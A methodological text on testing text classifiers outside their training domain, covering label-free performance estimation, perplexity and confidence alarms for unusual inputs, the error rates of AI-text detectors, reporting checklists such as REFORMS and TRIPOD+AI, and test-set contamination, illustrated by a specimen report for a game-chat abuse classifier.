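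Only two of the 29 datasets are text. On both, agreement and the fitted threshold were fairly good at choosing between models. On Civil Comments, they scored 0.82 and 0.81, while the change in average confidence scored −0.10. On Amazon reviews, the three scores were 0.81, 0.75 and −0.23. A method that ranks models correctly can still overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points.

A company that uses one classifier in many games may instead want to know where it does worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used a second model to predict which texts a classifier would get wrong, then ranked domains by the predicted errors. For offensive tweets from 15 American cities, the rankings from the best second model, Gemma 3 12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order. For 15 categories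 of Amazon reviews, the correlation was −0.02 with Gemma and 0.39 with the best of the other models.

This is partly because accuracy varied less between the product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 2.8 for the cities, so small errors in the estimates could change the ranking. The company could use such a ranking to decide which game's chat to label first, but should not use it as a substitute for labelling.

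*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimates of a model's performance become unreliable when the data shifts because they are based only on evidence from that model. The paper's method adds guidance from a more general model.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A team can also watch for texts that differ from the training data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguished two kinds of difference. New subject matter changes the features that determine the label, as when a system for booking flights gets a request for meal vouchers. New style or setting changes features that have little to do with the label, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, where "beautifully" is still a sign of praise.

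They compared two alarms. One goes off when the classifier's confidence is low. The other uses a language model fine-tuned on the training texts and goes off when a text's perplexity is high, meaning that the model finds its T tokens hard to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

For new subject matter, confidence worked better. When a classifier that knew five categories of news received articles from other categories, low confidence separated new from familiar articles with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for perplexity. For new style, perplexity nearly always worked better. But it was a poor guide to whether the classifier was making more mistakes:

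| Training data | New texts | AUROC of the perplexity alarm | AUROC of the confidence alarm | Change in the classifier's accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.99 | 0.58 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 0.98 | 0.66 | −1.8 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 0.97 | 0.76 | −12.2 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.95 | 0.79 | −22.6 |

The perplexity alarm flagged Yelp reviews almost perfectly, although the classifier did slightly better on them than on its own test data. It flagged RTE, another inference dataset, just as reliably, and accuracy there fell by more than 22 points. Confidence predicted errors somewhat better than perplexity in these four cases, but it failed on HANS, with an AUROC of 0.55, because the word-overlap shortcut makes a classifier confident even when it is wrong.

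Repetition can make the perplexity alarm rate new texts as less unusual than familiar ones. On pairs of sentences that differed only by an antonym, its AUROC was 0.05 because the repeated words made the new texts easier to predict. These experiments used models with little more than 100 million parameters, and a larger classifier narrowed the gap between the alarms on one shift in style. Even a better alarm would measure how unusual a text is rather than whether its label is right.

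A perplexity alarm trained on news comments would go off for nearly all game chat, which the company already knows is different from news comments. The company would learn more by training the alarm on last month's chat and labelling extra messages when this month's chat looks unusual. Even then, the alarm would not go off if players kept typing "ez" as often as before but had begun to use it as an insult.

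### AI-text detectors in the field

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of AI authorship by about three, the same factor as for the company's classifier on chat. If a tenth of the texts were AI-written, only about 24% of the flags would be correct.

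OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July, citing its low accuracy. When it announced the tool, OpenAI had warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could be extremely confident and wrong on texts unlike its training data. OpenAI published no error rates from actual use, so we can't tell how the classifier's performance in use compared with its test results. Those results were already good reason not to rely on a flag.

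#### Non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to label English text as AI-written if a non-native speaker had written it. Because they compared different groups of writers, the difference could have come from language, topic or something else. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) held topic and author fixed by running 13 public detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after professional editing.

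The study treats manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human-written. The share of these wrongly flagged ranged from 0.0% for one detector to 100.0% for another. Editing lowered the rate for the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. So style affects the detectors even when the author and content stay the same, but no single kind of English avoids false flags from all of them. The study includes no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot measure the gap that Liang and colleagues reported. One author works for the editing firm that supplied the data.

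The gap does not seem to affect every detector. Isley and colleagues tested newer commercial detectors and found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants. A school that reads about bias in AI detectors therefore has to test its own detector on writing like its students'.

#### Vendors' claims and academic abstracts

GPTZero's makers claim that it catches 99.6% of AI-written text with a false positive rate of 0.08%, and Pangram's makers claim near-zero false positives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) compares such claims with results on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology.

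| Share flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013 to 2015 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023 to 2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Recent abstracts reworded by a language model | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts that a language model wrote from recent articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The researchers could safely treat only the old abstracts as human-written. Finding no flags among 306 of them puts the false positive rate below about 1%, which is compatible with the vendors' claims but too imprecise to confirm them. The last row more clearly challenges GPTZero's claims, because the detector missed about 15% of fully AI-written abstracts, although the version and decision rule may differ from those in its maker's test.

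Karr and colleagues say the flags on recent originals are inconsistent with advertised false positive rates below 1%, but are not confirmed false positives. Some of the abstracts' writers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts. It flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so the field's usual style probably doesn't trigger it on its own. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or human academic writing may have changed since 2015. Distinguishing these explanations would require recent abstracts that someone had observed or recorded being written.

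Whether the flags in the third row are errors depends on what the label means. The language model received only the abstract and an instruction to improve it, so the ideas were the authors' own but much of the wording may not have been. Pangram flagged 80% of these texts, which is correct if the rule forbids all AI rewriting but would be a false accusation in each case if the rule allows help with language. A university has to settle that rule before it can label a sample of its students' work and count a detector's errors.

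## Reporting an out-of-domain test

The company's classifier is 95% accurate on news comments and 70% accurate on game chat, and in live chat only 1.5% of its flags would be right. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without knowing which texts it comes from, can't tell whether to use the classifier.

### What to include

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
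| The intended use: who writes the texts, and what happens to a flagged one | The same error rate can be fine for one use and unacceptable for another |
| Every source, with its dates, its origin and any copies it shares with the training data | Shared texts raise the score, and a shared origin can hide shortcuts |
| How each source's labels became "abusive" or "harmless" | Another mapping can change the score without changing a single prediction |
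| How and when the team chose the test sets | A team that has seen the scores can pick sets that flatter its classifier |
| Which data the team used for each choice of settings, seed or prompt | A source that helped to choose the classifier is no longer an unseen test |
| The threshold, and the data that set it | A threshold chosen with test labels is not available on launch day |
| The score on every source, beside the mean and the lowest | A good mean can include a source where the classifier fails |
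| The true and false positive rates | Readers can work out precision for their own base rate |
| Precision at the expected base rate | It shows how much of the moderators' time would go on harmless texts |
| Intervals, and the unit behind them | Lines from one match are not independent |
| The target-trained reference | It separates harder texts from failed transfer |
| Simple baselines trained on the same data | They show whether the classifier's design adds anything |

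A count of datasets is of little use unless the reader also knows where they came from. Larson and Leach found that 29 of the 34 papers they surveyed tested document classification only on data from the tobacco-litigation archive behind RVL-CDIP. Of the other five, two used private collections that nobody can check. The remaining three used the same 1988 tax forms and reported accuracies of at least 99.99%, so the forms are too easy for their use as a second dataset to add much information.

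A weak baseline makes any new method look good. Shen and colleagues note that recent papers on AI-text detection often compared their detectors with a 2019 classifier that was trained on GPT-2's output and never fine-tuned on the new benchmark. On the peer reviews in IntelLabs, that classifier has an AUROC of 0.605, while an ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuned on the benchmark's data reaches 1.000. On FAID, the benchmark's specialised detector was about two points more accurate than the fine-tuned RoBERTa on familiar kinds of text, but about ten points less accurate on an unfamiliar kind. A report that left out either the simple baseline or the unfamiliar texts would have missed this reversal.

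### A specimen report

Suppose the company also tested its classifier on three other sources: a news site that supplied no training data, a forum, and a public dataset of chat from a second game. Each test set has 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless texts. The company's report could read as follows.

> The classifier flags abusive lines in the English chat of one online game, and moderators read every flagged line. About 0.5% of lines are abusive. The company trained it on news-site comments whose labels count all swearing as abuse. The game's rule counts only abuse aimed at somebody, and labellers applied that rule to both sets of chat. The news site and the forum count all swearing. No test text matches a training comment, even when case and punctuation are ignored. The developers of the underlying encoder have not published its training data, so that data may include the public chat. The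 company chose the four new sources before training the classifier, and it ran each test once. It chose all settings, including the threshold of 0.5, on held-out news comments.

| Test set | Abuse caught | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments, same sites as in training | 91% | 1% | 95% | 91% |
| New news site | 88% | 2% | 93% | 88% |
| Forum | 76% | 6% | 85% | 80% |
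| The game's own chat | 60% | 20% | 70% | 68% |
| Second game's chat | 56% | 24% | 66% | 65% |
| Mean of the four new sources | 70% | 13% | 78.5% | 75% |
| Worst of the four | 56% | 24% | 66% | 65% |

> The baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, trained on the same comments. A classifier with the same design as the main one, but trained on the game's own chat, is 82% accurate on that chat. The game's chat comes from 100 matches over eight weeks. Resampling whole matches gives 95% intervals of 67% to 73% for accuracy, 56% to 64% for the share of abuse caught and 17% to 23% for the share of harmless lines flagged. Of the 200 harmless lines flagged, 60 contain swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. In 100,000 live messages, the main classifier would catch 300 of 500 abusive ones and flag 19,900 harmless ones, so 1.5% of its flags would be right. The company does not consider it ready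 for this use.

The same results also fit into a much more cheerful paragraph:

> Our abuse classifier generalises well to new domains. Its average accuracy is 82% (± 0.8 points) on 10,000 texts from five datasets. On game chat, 75% of its flags are correct. With an optimised threshold its accuracy there is 76%, within six points of a model trained on game chat.

Every number in that paragraph is correct, but one of the five datasets is the in-distribution test, and the average falls to 78.5% without it. The 0.8-point margin of error is calculated with each text as one sample. It grows to about 20 points if each of the four new sources counts as one sample instead.

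The 75% is precision on a sample that is half abusive. The 76% depends on a threshold that the company could find only with labelled chat, while the threshold it planned to launch with gives 70%. The paragraph leaves out the false positive rate, so readers can't discover the 19,900 false alarms. It also doesn't mention that counting words does nearly as well on game chat.

### Which claims the results support

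The claim "It works on these four sources" needs a definition of "works", preferably one the company wrote down before the test. If the limit is a false positive rate of 2%, the classifier works on only one of the four, the new news site. If it had met the limit on all four, the claim would cover more texts like those tested, but the false positive rate on a fifth source could still be higher than on any of them.

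"It ranks above that model under this shift" is a claim about a difference. The specimen table puts the company's classifier two points above the baseline on the game's chat, with a margin of about three points on its own accuracy. That does not settle the matter, because both classifiers read the same 2,000 lines and only the lines that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there are d such lines among n, and the lines are independent, the margin on the difference is roughly

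$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

The margin is 1.4 points with 200 such lines, so the classifier's advantage is probably real, but it is 2.4 points with 600, and the baseline could then be just as good. The company should therefore publish the number of such lines, d, or each classifier's label for every line. Clustering of lines within matches widens both margins.

Even a clear difference may apply only to the two trained classifiers in the comparison. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science based on machine learning, separate claims about a learned model from claims about a learning algorithm. Their example of the first is a model that forecasts influenza outbreaks, where the question is whether that model will do as well in other years. Their example of the second is an algorithm that assigns refugees to places where they are likely to find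 work. Its developers claimed that governments could use the approach, not that anyone should use the particular model they had trained. To claim that a training method performs better in new domains, researchers have to repeat the training with several seeds and preferably with several training sources. One run of each method is not enough, because the 100 BERT runs gave such different results on the same HANS pairs.

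The claim that a classifier is ready for a particular use is the hardest to support. The test needs recent texts from that use, labels that follow that use's rule, and the threshold the company will launch with, and the error rates must fall below limits the company set in advance. The company should also do a trial run before acting on any flags. Ranking classifiers is not enough, since the best of several may still be unusable. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for models that predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes, states that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A claim of readiness should therefore name the classifier's version, the threshold and the period of the test, since next year's chat may be different.

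### What existing guidance covers

Four widely known formats cover different parts of the list. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that accompany a released model. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the GenBench taxonomy and an evaluation card based on it. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the 32 items in REFORMS. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items.

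| | Model cards | GenBench card | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use or population | Yes | Only the study's motivation | Yes | Yes |
| How training and test data differ | Describes each dataset | Yes, in detail | Sources of each, and whether the test data are representative | Yes |
| Copies shared by training and test data | No | No | Yes | Only in a definition |
| How researchers selected the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
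| Threshold | Yes | No | No | Yes, for studies that develop a model |
| Results for separate groups or sources | Yes | No | No | Yes for key groups, and for sources if examined |
| Intervals or other uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baselines | No | No | Yes | No |
| Where the results should not hold | Yes | No | Yes | As part of the limitations |

None of them has a separate item for precision at the base rate in use.

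The GenBench card is the only one designed for tests of generalisation. Researchers mark the motivation of the test, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, where the shift came from and which stage of training it follows. The company would mark a practical motivation, generalisation across domains, a "full" shift (both the texts and the meaning of the labels change), naturally occurring data, and a shift between fine-tuning and testing. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which this report calls concept shift. The card has no place to record the size of the shift, a gap they acknowledge.

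REFORMS is the most comprehensive checklist for a scientific paper, but Kapoor and colleagues exclude products like the company's from its scope. They argue that a firm can often check whether its predictions come true, and that this is a better test than any checklist. This works for predicting ad clicks, but nobody tells the company which abusive lines its classifier missed, so it has to pay for labels to get the same feedback.

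TRIPOD+AI comes closest to the specimen in its coverage of differences between data sources. It requires researchers to identify how the training and evaluation data differ in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors, and to compare the distributions of important variables. They must also give access to the study's protocol or state that none exists, which helps readers see when the researchers chose their tests. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist measures how a study is reported and not how good the study is, so a complete report of a bad test complies with it.

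Newer guidance adds items for language models and more detail about independent units. TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM, two medical checklists published online in 2024, cover details such as the model's version, the prompt and the number of attempts per question. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends filling in its checklist, which starts with the target claim and the independent unit, before anyone opens the final test set. It treats "10-fold cross-validation" without a stated unit as a warning sign.

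*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* is a recent text-classification study reported under TRIPOD-LLM. It reports 4,321 training records, each of which is one judgement about one kind of bias in a medical study. One medical study can supply several records, so readers also need the number of studies.

### How far published papers comply

The closest evidence on text classifiers comes from *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of 421 papers that apply language processing to students' evaluations of their teachers.

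| Reported in the paper | Share of 421 papers |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 97.4% |
| Comparison with a baseline | 58.9% |
| How annotators labelled the texts | 57.2% |
| Error analysis | 22.1% |
| Agreement between annotators | 12.8% |
| External validation | 7.8% |

Some of these items don't apply to every paper, but external validation (testing on data from elsewhere) was rare with every kind of method. It appeared in 5.0% of the papers using classical machine learning, 14.1% of those using pre-trained encoders and similar models, and 3 of the 34 using large language models.

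Medical imaging does somewhat better. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found external validation in 27 of 78 studies, with a median drop in accuracy of 6.4 points. The true median drop could be larger if researchers were less likely to publish bad results. Only one of the 12 studies on regulated devices disclosed a complete model card and dataset card.

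Overall compliance scores vary too much to summarise in one number. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that studies using machine learning met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, although many were probably finished before the checklist appeared in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found an average of 60% across 28 studies. Such averages also count a missing threshold no more heavily than a missing funding statement.

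Publishing a checklist does not guarantee that authors will use it. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology papers. Only 27.6% gave the exact version of the language model, and 41.1% gave the full prompts. The share with full prompts fell from 51.6% before the TRIPOD-LLM checklist came out to 30.3% in the five months after. This fall is weak evidence against the checklist, because most of the later authors had probably submitted their papers before they could read it.

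A checklist may work better when authors have to fill it in to get published. Kapoor and colleagues note that about half of the 2018 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, came with code and data. The next year, the conference used a checklist that recommended sharing them, and more than three quarters of papers did so. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, which found that 93% did not share it. The company should therefore publish its per-source counts with the report, even if it cannot release the players' messages.

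Dated plans are still uncommon. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* covers nine studies that used language models to read pathology reports, and only two had registered a protocol. Readers of the other seven can't easily check whether the researchers chose their tests before or after seeing results.

### When nobody knows what a language model has read

If the company replaced its classifier with a prompted commercial model, it might not be able to complete the second row of the reporting list. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for copies of a test set.

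Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing. They labelled a shift "assumed" when researchers claimed that the test data differed from the training data without checking how the two were related. The share of papers with an assumed shift had grown over the previous five years, mostly in tests that used a pre-trained model directly. Yet public test sets remain the usual choice. Suh and colleagues found 109 studies that tested language models on radiology cases. Of these, 71 used public data, and none of those 71 had reworded it.

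"Unseen" can mean one of three things: the model has never read the labelled examples, it has never read the texts even without their labels, or it has never read any text of that kind. A large language model has almost certainly read some game chat, so the company can hardly claim that the domain is new to it. This does not matter for the company's purposes, because next month's messages will be game chat too. The test would be spoiled if the model had read the test messages with their labels, since it will get no such help with live messages. A researcher who wants to show that a model copes with new domains has a harder problem, because the test must rule out familiarity with the domain.

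Hupkes and colleagues mention a provocative argument that nearly everything people do with a large English-language model is close to its training data, so little generalisation is needed. They don't endorse it, but they think researchers who believe this of their own set-up should say so and explain why.

A report can state what the team knows about the model's exposure to the test data. *MS-MLB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing multiple sclerosis from blood samples, proposes that people who submit models disclose any exposure to its data. Its organisers could then label each result as fold-trained, holdout-only or pretrained. A text benchmark could do the same and add the label "exposure unknown". The company could write that it did not use its 2,000 lines for training, prompts or tuning, that the lines come from private logs, and that players wrote them after the model's stated training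 cut-off. For the second game's chat, it could write only that the model may have been trained on the dataset, including its labels.

A test text's date and privacy are good evidence, but not proof, that the model was not trained on it. A provider can update a model without changing its name, which is one reason to record the exact version and the date of the test. Some services also keep the texts customers send and may train later models on them. The company should check the terms of service before reusing the same texts.

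A team can roughly check a model's score on a public dataset by testing the model on new texts. Suppose a prompted model is 90% accurate on 1,000 public lines and 84% accurate on 1,000 new lines that the team collected and labelled in the same way. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about three points, so it is probably not chance. The model may have memorised the public labels, or the new lines may be harder. To find out which, the team can run a classifier with known training data on both sets. If its accuracy also falls by about six points, the new lines are probably harder. If its accuracy doesn't fall, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

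Unknown exposure to the test data is most misleading when ranking models. If one model was trained on the public labels and another was not, the first can score higher without being any better at recognising abuse. A team choosing between two such models should compare them on its own private lines of text.
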